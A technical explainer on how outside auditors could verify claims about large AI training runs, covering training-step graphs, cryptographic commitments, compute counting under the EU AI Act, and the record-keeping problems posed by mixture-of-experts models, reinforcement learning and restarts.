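# Verifiable records and third-party auditing of large AI training runs

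## What a training run consists of, and what an auditor might check

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with the model's weights, a set of numbers that are usually random at first, and adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts its training data well. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that outsiders rarely enter. Most of what outsiders know about a run's data, method and amount of computation comes from what the company chooses to disclose. Researchers on verifiable training study what records a company would have to keep for outsiders to check those disclosures, and what the outsiders would have to do with the records.

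The EU's AI Act relies on developers to calculate their own training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Developers of models above this threshold must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks and supply the information that shows the model meets the condition, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The Commission can also designate an unreported model if it learns of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". That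 is probably true of providers, but outsiders have neither the code nor the logs. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, object that transparency laws of this kind rest on trust in the provider, with no technical proof of the figures.

Cryptographers were the first to study a general version of the problem, in a field called verifiable computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques for proving that someone carried out a computation correctly, where checking the proof typically takes much less computation than redoing the work. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud judged these techniques impractically slow for training and looked for checks that need less computation but give less certainty. They built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues for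 settling who owns a model by re-running parts of its training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit combined similar checks with monitoring of the chips so that governments could enforce rules on large runs.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch, a small portion of the training data. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model and compare its outputs with the right answers to compute the loss, a single number that is large when the model predicts badly. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise for a slight increase in each weight. The optimiser, a fixed update rule, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

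A model with one weight can illustrate a training step. Suppose the weight w is 1, the model predicts w times x, and the batch holds one example in which x is 2 and the right answer is 3. The forward pass gives a prediction of 2 and, taking the squared error as the loss, a loss of (2 − 3)² = 1. The backward pass gives a gradient of 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4. If the optimiser subtracts a tenth of the gradient, the weight becomes 1.4, and the model would now predict 2.8, with a loss of 0.04. Training a large language model repeats these steps with hundreds of billions of weights, and the right answers are the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text.

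Each piece of arithmetic in the example is an operation. In a real model the operations are bigger, and they work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. For example, a matrix multiplication takes two tensors and produces a third. A dataflow graph shows each operation as a node and each tensor as an arrow from the operation that produces it to the one that uses it. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's widely used software for training models, which represents the whole job as a dataflow graph, including the reading of data and the update rule as well as the model's own arithmetic. The graph is useful to an auditor because it shows which operations depend on which others. Anyone who has an operation's definition and its input tensors can compute the output and compare it with the recorded output.

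A pass through the graph also leaves something behind for the next pass. The state is everything that carries over: the weights, any values that the optimiser keeps (many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Write S₀ for the state before training and Bᵢ for the batch at step i. The run is then a chain of states S₀, S₁, ... Sₙ in which

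Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ)

for every i from 0 to n − 1. The transition function f stands for the whole graph of one step, forward pass, backward pass and update together. A checkpoint is a saved copy of one of these states. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use nearly the same notation in a system for certifying runs, and they define cheating as a count: the number of recorded steps whose new state differs from what f gives. This turns a vague question about whether a company trained its model honestly into n separate equations, and someone with f, Sᵢ and Bᵢ can check any one of them without redoing the others.

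The equations hold only if the description is complete. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, fixes the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy and other replay metadata. Together, these determine the order of batches, the optimiser, the randomness and the numerical settings. Even then, honest runs on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so *OVIG* accepts a set of trajectories, though it is hard to decide how wide that set should be.

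### Spreading a step over thousands of chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of language models from Meta, the largest of which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 chips, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Each batch held 16 million tokens, so the roughly 16.55 trillion tokens that Meta projected for this amount of computation would take about a million steps.

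No single chip could hold the state of such a model, so Meta split it. In one configuration, tensor parallelism cut individual weight tensors into pieces for 8 chips, and pipeline parallelism divided the model's layers into stages across 16 such groups, so one copy of the model took 128 chips. Data parallelism then ran 128 copies side by side, each on its own share of the batch. For training on very long texts, Meta rearranged the same 16,384 chips into 8 copies, with each text cut into segments spread over 16 groups of chips. This changed where the operations ran without changing the model, so a record that describes only one layout would be wrong for part of the run.

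All copies of the model must have the same new weights before the next step, so the chips use collectives, communications in which many chips combine or share tensors. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with four chips, each of which has computed its own gradient, divided into four slices. A reduce-scatter adds up the matching slices and leaves each chip with one of the four sums. An all-gather then shares the sums so that every chip has all four. Together, these two operations are equivalent to an all-reduce, which, according to *ZipCCL* (2026), keeps the copies of the model consistent. These exchanges make up most of the traffic. When *NIXT* (2026), a monitoring tool, profiled the 340-billion-weight model Nemotron-4 on 2,048 chips, reduce-scatter accounted for 58.5% of the bytes and all-gather for 41.2%.

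Clusters have grown since Llama 3. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's software for clusters of more than 100,000 chips across several buildings, where a message between buildings takes about thirty times as long as one within a rack. An auditor who examines a single chip in such a cluster sees only a small part of the state and a small part of f, and needs to know how the parts fit together to check even one equation.

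### Hashes and commitments

A state of this size is too large to hand over at every step, and the company would not want to hand it over anyway, so it can provide a cryptographic hash instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today and show the dataset to an auditor next year. The auditor hashes the dataset and checks that the result matches the published value. A short value that fixes data without revealing it is called a commitment. If the data is easy to guess, the company mixes in a secret random number before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash their guesses and look for a match. A commitment proves that the data has not changed since the hash was published, but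 not that the data was accurate or that the company trained on it. Much of the work on verifiable training aims to provide this missing evidence.

### The trainer and the auditor

The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it. The auditor is an outside party that checks those claims without trusting the trainer. Much of the literature calls them Prover and Verifier. The most obvious example is an AI company and a regulator. In *OVIG*, the trainer is a hired provider that might skip work the customer has paid for.

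A trainer can lie about a run by naming a dataset other than the one it used, misstating its settings, leaving steps out of the record, or presenting one model's record with another model's weights. It can also understate how many chips it has. A company just over a legal threshold has a reason to understate its compute, while a provider that bills for compute has a reason to overstate it. Liu and Sharma consider researchers, who might conceal that test questions were in the training data.

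The designers of an auditing scheme choose how cunning a trainer to guard against. Shavit supposes a trainer that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so a check can deter cheating even if it isn't certain to catch it. He also allows that a determined trainer might spend more computation on forging a record than on the original run, so he wants schemes that make forgery take as many resources as possible, until evasion becomes impractical. Liu and Sharma let the trainer control the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and assume only that it cannot break standard cryptography or tamper undetected with one protected piece of the recording software.

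The trainer also has reasons to distrust the auditor. Choi and colleagues assume the auditor is allowed to see the training data and weights and will keep them secret, and they leave confidentiality to later work. A company with valuable weights may well refuse an audit on those terms.

### Four claims

A trainer might want to establish any of four things: that a given set of weights came from a given procedure, that the run did or did not use certain data, that it used no more than a stated amount of compute, and that nothing else ran on the hardware. Each claim requires quite different evidence.

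To link weights to a procedure, the auditor needs an exact specification of f, commitments to the batches and to enough of the states, and a way to test whether the recorded steps follow f. The final state must match the weights the company released. The starting state also needs a rule, because a chain of correct steps proves little if the trainer could start from any state. Shavit proposes that every run start from a known random generator and a short seed. Signed statements about the run can't replace testing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a trainer can sign and bind to the hash of a model file, including dataset versions, code, random seeds and chip types. A valid signature shows who made a statement and which file it concerns, but the statement may still be false. The auditor could re-run everything, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so routinely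 would spend as much on compute as all the developers combined.

It is harder to prove that a document was absent from the training set than that it was present. To prove presence, the trainer needs a commitment that includes the document and evidence that the step in question used the batch containing it. Proving absence requires accounting for every batch of every step, because the document could have been used in any unrecorded step. Liu and Sharma offer exact answers to both kinds of query about the committed record, but only probabilistic assurance that the record matches the run. Choi and colleagues concede that any practical check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. Even with a complete and accurate record, searching for a document's hash will not find a paraphrase of it or text generated by another model that was trained on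 it.

An auditor can calculate a run's compute in two ways, and the Commission's guidelines provide for both. The first is to count the operations in one step of the graph and multiply by the number of steps, which requires a record already shown to be genuine. The second is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and the speed of each chip. At the 400 trillion operations per second per chip that Meta reported for one configuration, 16,384 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in under 18 days and reach the full Llama 3 budget in about 67. Those chips were running at 41% of their peak speed, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips, the number of days and the peak speed would get almost two and a half times the true figure. That is still a valid upper bound and may be enough for a run far below the threshold, but it can't show whether a run near the threshold crossed it. If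 the rule also counts computation spent on generating training data or on an earlier model that supplied the starting weights, the record has to cover that too.

No record of a declared run can support the claim that nothing else ran. Suppose two companies hold identical, truthful records of the same run, but one left its spare chips idle while the other used them to train a second model. Every hash, checkpoint and re-run step would be the same for both, so no test of the records could tell the companies apart. Shavit concedes that a company that voluntarily published hashed records of its large runs would not thereby prove that it had no others.

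The evidence has to come from outside the record, from an inventory of the chips and measurements of what they were doing. For example, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most often used for training, and fitted a statistical model to the periods of permitted work (idling and running finished models). The resulting monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. The method still depends on the operator's declaration, because the model of permitted work is built from a recording of that work. Kimpson found that an incomplete or corrupt recording can undermine the check, sometimes without warning, so an auditor would need to control how the recording is made.

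## Writing the training step down as a graph

To check one of the equations Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ), an auditor needs f in a form they can read and run. The trainer can save f to a file as a dataflow graph, which lists every operation with its inputs and outputs. The trainer's own code, usually a Python program written with PyTorch or JAX (two toolkits for building models), is harder to check because what it computes also depends on settings files, library versions and the machine it runs on.

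### State inside the graph

Engineers used dataflow graphs to process large datasets before TensorFlow, but those systems didn't let an operation change its inputs, which made updating a model's weights slow. Abadi and colleagues cite one such system that took 20 seconds to send out the weights and collect updates from five machines. TensorFlow lets some nodes hold state. A Variable node stores weights in memory, a Read node outputs their current value, and an AssignAdd node adds a tensor to them. Variables can also hold the optimiser's running averages, so all of f fits in one graph.

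Once nodes have memory, the order in which they run matters, because reading a weight before an update gives a different value from reading it afterwards. In a companion white paper, Abadi and colleagues describe control dependencies, which are edges that carry no data and only make one node wait for another to finish.

TensorFlow also lets machines update shared weights without waiting for each other. Suppose one machine reads a weight of 2 and calculates that it should fall by 0.3. Meanwhile, another machine lowers the weight to 1.9. The first machine then applies its change and the weight becomes 1.6, but nothing in the graph shows that the change was calculated from a value of 2. An auditor therefore can't treat such a run as a chain of states. Also, if TensorFlow saves a checkpoint while a step is running, the file may contain none, some or all of that step's updates, so an auditor can't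 use it as either Sᵢ or Sᵢ₊₁. Trainers of large language models usually update all copies of the model together, which avoids the first problem, but they still have to save their checkpoints between steps.

### One step, node by node

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and predicts w times x. The batch holds one example in which x is 3 and the right answer is 5. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate, the fraction of the gradient that the optimiser subtracts, is 0.1. The graph of the step has eight nodes:

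| Node | Part of the step | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | State | read from Sᵢ | 2 |
| Example | Batch | read from Bᵢ | 3 and 5 |
| Prediction | Forward pass | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Error | Forward pass | 6 − 5 | 1 |
| Loss | Forward pass | ½ × 1² | 0.5 |
| Gradient for the prediction | Backward pass | equal to the error | 1 |
| Gradient for the weight | Backward pass | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| New weight | Update | 2 − 0.1 × 3 | 1.7 |

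The backward pass applies the chain rule to the forward pass. The slope of half the squared error is the error itself, which is why people include the half. The error here is 1, so a small increase in the prediction raises the loss by the same amount. A small increase in the weight raises the prediction by 3 times as much, so the gradient for the weight is 1 × 3 = 3. After the update, the model would predict 5.1 and the loss would fall to 0.005. TensorFlow includes a library that builds the backward-pass nodes automatically. It finds every path from the loss back to each weight and adds up the paths' contributions.

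The gradient for the weight depends on x, so an edge runs directly from the example to the backward pass. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) includes such edges in a graph of the full step, which it uses to settle disputes between computing providers who report different results for the same training job. It starts with a graph of the forward pass, adds the backward pass and the optimiser, and sorts the nodes so that everyone lists them in the same order.

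An auditor can check any row of the table without the other rows. If the trainer had recorded a new weight of 1.6, the auditor could find the mistake from the old weight, the gradient and the learning rate, without seeing the training example.

### Counting the operations

In a real model, the prediction node becomes a long series of matrix multiplications. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix gives mn numbers, each of which requires k multiplications and about k additions, so the product takes about 2mkn operations. The number of tokens in the batch is m, and the k × n matrix holds the weights.

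Each of these products leads to two more in the backward pass. In Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), the specification of a training step lists both explicitly. If C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the weights, and G is the gradient for C, then

gradient for A = G Bᵀ and gradient for B = Aᵀ G

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The layer before needs the gradient for A, and the optimiser needs the gradient for B. (The one-weight model has no earlier layer, so it needed only one backward multiplication.) Each product costs another 2mkn, which brings the total to 6mkn. Since kn is the number of weights in the matrix and m is the number of tokens, this is 6 operations per weight per token. Adding up over all the matrices and all the steps gives the usual estimate:

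training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than it had projected. The estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with Meta's own figure.

The auditor can also check the figure of 405 billion weights using the layer dimensions that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give. In each layer, four matrices for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, hold about 0.57 billion weights, and three larger matrices hold another 2.62 billion. The 126 layers together hold about 401.6 billion. The two tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion.

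The rule of 6 leaves out some work that appears in the graph. Attention compares pairs of tokens using multiplications that involve no weights. For texts of 2,048 tokens, these add about 2% to a layer's arithmetic if every pair is counted. The increase is proportional to the length of the text, so at 65,536 tokens it would be about two-thirds. The hardware may also do more arithmetic than the graph requires, because trainers often save memory by discarding tensors from the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 operations per weight per token. A law that limits training compute therefore has to specify whether repeated work counts toward the limit.

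Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using the specification to keep a running total of compute. The trainer declares a maximum before training, each step adds the compute calculated from the specification, and the total must stay below the maximum. This method covers only the steps that the trainer records.

### Getting a graph out of real code

ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models, is one of several options for exporting a graph from training code. Arun and colleagues mention it as a possible starting point for their own graphs. An auditor who receives only a forward pass in this format also needs the optimiser's settings and the rules for the backward pass.

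JAX and PyTorch can both export to StableHLO, a language for describing a model's computation. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* describes it as a portability layer between the toolkits used to write models and the compilers that prepare them for particular chips. A program consists of functions made up of operations, and the specification defines what each operation does, so an auditor can work out what a program should compute without reading the trainer's Python.

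For an audit, the trainer should export one function that includes the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* explains that, by default, gradients can't be calculated from a saved function. PyTorch's *Torch Export to StableHLO* gives an example that exports only a model's forward pass, with shapes taken from a sample batch of four images.

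Liu and Sharma's certification system writes the training step down as a graph. Their software records the code that runs during one step, exports the graph through JAX or PyTorch, and signs the resulting program. It uses the same copy whenever it has to re-run a step. The program keeps no state between steps, so the weights, optimiser values and data have to be supplied as inputs. The software also measures the program's size, because a graph can contain constants, and a dishonest trainer could hide training data there and leave it out of the declared batches. A program containing trillions of tokens would be suspiciously large, but a size limit couldn't rule out a few hidden examples.

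An export still leaves out much of what an auditor needs to reproduce a step exactly. The table compares a JAX export with the much fuller specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

| | JAX export | Specification of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Sizes of all tensors, or named variables for some of them | Sizes for every matrix multiplication |
| Precision | Number format of each tensor | Number formats, rounding rule, order of additions, chip model and versions of key software |
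| Random seeds | Only if the trainer supplies them as inputs or constants | Seeds for shuffling the data and for random operations in the model |
| Chip layout | Number of chips and how tensors divide among them | The same, with the type of parallelism and the groups of chips |
| Collectives | Type of collective and the chips taking part | The same, with the communication method and the order of additions |

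The number format of a tensor doesn't determine how a chip multiplies it. In a post to OpenXLA's developers, Danyluk listed the arithmetic the compiler used to multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers. CPUs and older GPUs used full 32-bit arithmetic at every setting, but newer GPUs could use TF32, a less precise format, for the inputs. Danyluk planned to let StableHLO programs specify which arithmetic to use. If a program doesn't specify this, the trainer and the auditor can run the same file and get different numbers.

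Collectives have a similar gap. StableHLO has operations for them, including all-gather and all-reduce, according to the documentation of EnzymeAD, a project that works with the language. An all-gather only copies numbers, so its result is always the same. When an all-reduce adds numbers, the computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore include the order in their specification.

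JAX describes the layout using numbered devices rather than particular physical chips, so an auditor can run the program on other hardware. However, a program exported for several chips will run only on the same number of chips. An auditor with 8 chips could not directly run a step exported for 16,384, and would need a version of the graph with the layout removed or a way to check single operations.

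Keeping exports as evidence also raises problems of compatibility and security. JAX guarantees that a saved program will run on versions up to six months newer than the one that exported it. StableHLO's window is five years, but an auditor who wants to re-run a JAX export after two years should still keep a copy of the old software. Exported programs can also include custom calls, which hand part of the work to code outside StableHLO. JAX warns users to load only files they trust, since a file can run any custom call registered in JAX's library. An auditor should therefore inspect the file for custom calls and run it on an isolated machine. A good place to start is the list JAX stores of safety checks that the trainer disabled during export.

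No existing tool turns ordinary training code into a specification as complete as the one in the table. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list building one among the open problems for their scheme. The tool would have to capture the forward and backward passes, the optimiser and the division of work among chips, and it should stop with an error at any operation it can't express. They argue that a faulty tool could harm only an honest trainer, whose run would fail to match its specification. That seems right for their scheme, which keeps the specification secret and tests the run against it with cryptographic proofs. But an auditor who only reads the specification, for example to count operations, could get a wrong answer without noticing. The format also assumes that the operations are known in advance, which isn't true of every run.

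### Specification, program, trace and weights

Even a perfect specification describes only what the trainer should run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a commitment to a specification, a dataset and starting weights is "a signed declaration of intent" until something ties it to physical work. The commitment still gives the auditor a fixed claim to check against other evidence.

The compiler turns the specification into a program for a particular machine, and this compiled program can look quite different from the specification. TensorFlow, for example, removes operations whose results are never used, merges duplicate calculations and works out constants in advance. It then runs each operation with a kernel, a piece of code written for a type of chip, and may have several kernels to choose from. If the auditor compiles the specification with the same compiler and settings and gets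 an identical file, they know that the trainer's program came from that specification, but not that the trainer ever ran it.

A trace is a log of the operations a machine reports running. TensorFlow came with a profiler that records traces across many devices, and the industry group MLCommons has a standard format, Chakra, that stores operations, their timing and the dependencies between them as a graph. Engineers use traces mainly to find out why a run is slow. For an auditor, a trace is evidence of what happened rather than what should have happened, but the trainer's software writes it and the trainer could edit or invent it. Traces also usually leave out the contents of tensors. A trace of the one-weight step would show a multiplication and how long it took, but would look the same if x were 4 instead of 3. Traces are probably most useful for catching contradictions, such as a layer wider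 than the specification allows or an operation the specification doesn't contain.

The final weights are weak evidence of how the trainer produced them. In the one-weight step, an input of 3 and a right answer of 5 moved w from 2 to 1.7. With the same loss and learning rate, an input of 1 and a right answer of −1 would also give a gradient of 3 and move w to 1.7. An auditor who saw only the starting weight and the new one could not tell which example the trainer had used.

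Arun and colleagues tie the graph to a particular run by adding to each node a hash of every input and output tensor. The trainer then commits to specific values at each operation, which an auditor can check by recomputing the operation.

This only works for tensors that the chip writes to memory. To save time, engineers write fused kernels, which carry out several operations together and keep the intermediate results inside the processor. A fused kernel for the one-weight model might calculate 2 × 3 − 5 and write out only the error, 1. The prediction of 6 would appear in the graph but not in memory, so the trainer could not hash it. The auditor could still check the error from the weight and the example, but would have to treat the two operations as one.

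Attention is the most important case. For a text of 2,048 tokens, each layer of Llama 3.1 405B compares pairs of tokens to produce about 537 million scores, and the fused kernel never stores the full set. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check attention as a single block, from its inputs to its output. To recompute one number in the output, a checker has to compare a token with the whole text. This takes about 262,000 multiplications, while one number in an ordinary matrix multiplication in the same layer can take as few as 16,384, about a sixteenth as many. Some other intermediate tensors are written to memory, including two in the larger matrices of each layer. The trainer doesn't have to hash these during training, because it can re-run the step and hash them when the auditor asks.

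## Runs whose graph changes as they go

The equation Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ) assumes that one graph describes every step and that the batches exist before the run starts. Modern runs often break both assumptions. The code can take different branches at different steps, some models send each token through different weights, reinforcement learning makes its own training data along the way, and staff restart and adjust the run. The general remedy is to log whatever the graph leaves open and treat it as one more input:

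Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the list of choices for step i. If an auditor re-runs the step with the logged choices and gets the recorded state, the state does follow from those choices. The auditor still needs some other way to find out whether the choices are genuine, and for a few of them no such way exists.

### Branches, shapes and recompiled programs

Some branches depend on numbers that the step computes. For example, trainers who use 16-bit arithmetic often multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. If the gradient overflows the number format, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. The factor is part of the state, and the overflow check depends only on Sᵢ and Bᵢ, so the trainer can write both branches into the graph and log nothing extra. TensorFlow and StableHLO have operations for branches and loops.

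Ordinary Python code doesn't turn into these operations by itself. If a Python "if" depends on a tensor's value, JAX's compiler stops with an error, and the programmer has to use a special conditional function instead. PyTorch's compiler normally ends the graph there, runs the "if" in Python and starts a second graph. An auditor who received only the graphs would have two fragments without the code that joins them. The trainer can either log the result of each decision or spend engineers' time rewriting the code so that one graph covers the whole step.

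Batch shapes can vary too. If one batch holds texts of 1,500 tokens and the next holds texts of 2,048, the compiler may produce a separate program for each, and the two programs may round differently. Padding every text to 2,048 tokens avoids this but wastes about 27% of the positions in the first batch. Otherwise, the trainer can keep a copy of every compiled program and a tiny log of which one ran at each step. Ruling out effects from code outside these programs, such as a script that sets the learning rate, is harder. The trainer can log the script's output as an input, and the auditor can compare it with the schedule in the specification.

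### When a router picks the path

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small sets of matrices, called experts, in place of one large set. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process that token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. A graph can include all the experts and the rule for choosing among them, so in principle Sᵢ and Bᵢ still determine which experts process each token, though in practice rounding can change the choice.

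Suppose the router gives expert A a score of 0.5001 and expert B a score of 0.5000, and only the higher-scoring expert runs. A second machine adds the same numbers in a different order and gets 0.4999 for A, so it sends the token to B. Let each expert be a single weight, with A = 2 and B = 1, and take the input of 3, right answer of 5 and learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example. The first machine predicts 6 and lowers A to 1.7. The second predicts 3, which gives an error of −2 and a gradient of −6, and raises B to 1.6. A difference of 0.0002 in a score has changed which weight the step updates. In a dense model, one without experts, such a small difference would usually have a small effect, and the auditor could allow for it with a tolerance. With a tolerance wide enough to accept both of these results, the auditor would not catch much cheating.

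Exact ties also occur. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.5001 and 0.5000 both round to 0.5. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the specification include a rule for ties, such as choosing by expert number.

Near-ties seem to be common. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates text with the model and another trains on it. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a generation program to produce a 30-billion-weight model's answers to 2,048 maths problems, then ran the same text through a training program with the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two copies of one program on identical chips should differ less, but an auditor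 using other hardware or software could see differences on this scale.

Their remedy is to record the experts that the generation program chose and make the training program use them. If L is the logged set of experts for a token and zₑ is the new score for expert e, the layer weights that expert's output by

gₑ = exp(zₑ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summing over the experts j in L

The log fixes which experts run, but the training program still calculates how much each one contributes, so the router can keep learning. Replay roughly halved the measured gap between the two programs' probabilities, bringing it close to the gap for a dense model. In a ten-step test, it added 3.45% to the time per token, and it used up to 2.5 gigabytes of extra memory on each machine.

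Some companies now keep such logs for their own purposes. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. But the logs are large. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system, estimates roughly 60 megabytes for one text of 32,000 tokens, given 60 layers, 8 experts per token and 4 bytes per choice. At that rate, a run on 15.6 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would need about 30 petabytes. Using one byte per choice, which can distinguish 256 experts, would reduce this to about 7.5 petabytes. A trainer whose hardware gives the same result every time could instead store a hash of each step's choices and regenerate the choices when the auditor asks.

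Ma and colleagues designed replay for a company that trusts its own log. A dishonest trainer could log false choices, and a replay would reproduce them. The auditor should therefore recalculate the scores and accept a logged expert only if its score is within rounding error of the winning scores. For example, 0.5000 would pass against a winning score of 0.5001, but 0.3 would fail against 0.6. The trainer could still choose either expert in every near-tie, and it isn't clear how much it could do with that freedom.

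The specification also has to describe how the run used the router. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the generation program tries alternative experts by design, so an accurate log would fail the test unless the auditor knew the rule for choosing them. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes replaying the generation program's choices from replaying choices that the training program made with older weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses a bias that replay introduces into the gradient because the current router might not choose the logged experts. The same batch can therefore lead to different new weights depending on the kind of replay. Experts can also move between chips during a run. *RoutePack* (2026) moves them while keeping their logged numbers fixed, which suggests that a record should identify experts by number and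 list their locations separately.

### Training data made during the run

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from existing text. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the better ones more likely. The batch doesn't exist until the model has produced it:

Bᵢ = g(Sⱼ, p, r, e), with j ≤ i

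Here g is the generation program, p the tasks, r the random numbers used to select tokens, and e any input from outside the model, such as a tool's answers and the scores. The auditor now has two equations to check, and the second can involve as much hardware as the first. For one run of a 744-billion-weight model, RadixArk split 64 chips equally between generation and training.

The state Sⱼ is often older than Sᵢ because waiting for the slowest attempt would leave chips idle. In the asynchronous mode of RadixArk's system, Miles, generation continues while training runs, and each update uses whichever groups of attempts have finished. The contents of a batch therefore depend on timing, which a random seed can't reproduce. Weights can also change halfway through an attempt. The trainer needs to log which attempts entered each update and which version of the weights produced each token, and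 to keep all those versions. To reduce storage, Miles can save only the bytes that changed since the last version, with a checksum for each resulting tensor.

Miles also discards some groups, for example because an attempt took too long, every attempt got the same score, or the weights that generated them were too old. The record should include these groups too, because a trainer can shape a model by choosing which attempts to keep, and because the discarded attempts used compute that a count of training steps would miss.

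Even an honest trainer can end up with a false record. When a model uses tools over several turns, software converts its tokens into messages and back, which may change the tokens. Miles stores the original tokens and matches each returning message to the stored one. Its loosest matching setting ignores tool calls, and RadixArk warns that the training program may then train the model on a tool call it never made, without raising an error. *T1* (2026), which also records tokens and expert choices, likewise notes that the accuracy of a replay depends on the accuracy of the record.

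An auditor with the weights, the tasks and the random numbers could in principle regenerate every attempt. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that generation and training programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. Suppose a random number below the probability of "yes" selects "yes", and one above it selects "no". If the number is 0.60005, a program that calculates a probability of 0.6001 writes "yes" and one that calculates 0.6000 writes "no". Everything after that word may then differ. This can happen without random selection too. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a generation program that always chose the most likely token began an answer with "The problem states that". The training program, with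 the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break after "states".

The same work introduces VeXact, a generation program that matches the training program's probabilities bit for bit by using the same arithmetic routines and always adding numbers in the same order. Exact matching can also make training more stable, which gives companies their own reason to want it. When a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model was trained with a standard generation program, its average score fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.753. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) obtains exact matches even when the training and generation programs split their matrices over different numbers of chips.

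Exact matching slows generation, and few models support it so far. Miles offers it only for two dense models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and only for the probability of each sampled token. Where it works, an auditor can pass a logged attempt through the model once, instead of regenerating it token by token, and use the logged random numbers to check each token. Without exact matching, the auditor can check only that the logged tokens were plausible.

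The outside inputs are harder to check. If a score comes from a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the auditor can apply the rule again. If the score comes from another model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require a separate record of how the trainer made that model. Tools that run in a sandbox are also fairly easy to re-run, provided the trainer keeps the sandbox. In RadixArk's 744-billion-weight run, each attempt's sandbox was deleted afterwards, but an auditor could rebuild it from the standard image. However, each attempt had a limit of one hour of real time, and a slower machine might reach a different point by then, so the trainer would have to log where each attempt stopped.

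An auditor who repeats an old web search can't expect the same results. The log shows only what the trainer claims the search engine returned, even if the trainer hashed it at the time. Allen and colleagues describe oracles, trusted systems that fetch data and can show which source it came from. An oracle would make it harder for the trainer to invent an answer, but every tool call would have to go through it, and it can't show that the source's answer was true. For tool calls made without an oracle or a signature from the service, the auditor has to trust the trainer's record or exclude those calls from the claim.

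### Restarts and changes by staff

The graph stays fixed for most of pre-training, but most runs are interrupted. In their report on Llama 3, Meta's researchers counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest model, about one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. Known or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of the rest.

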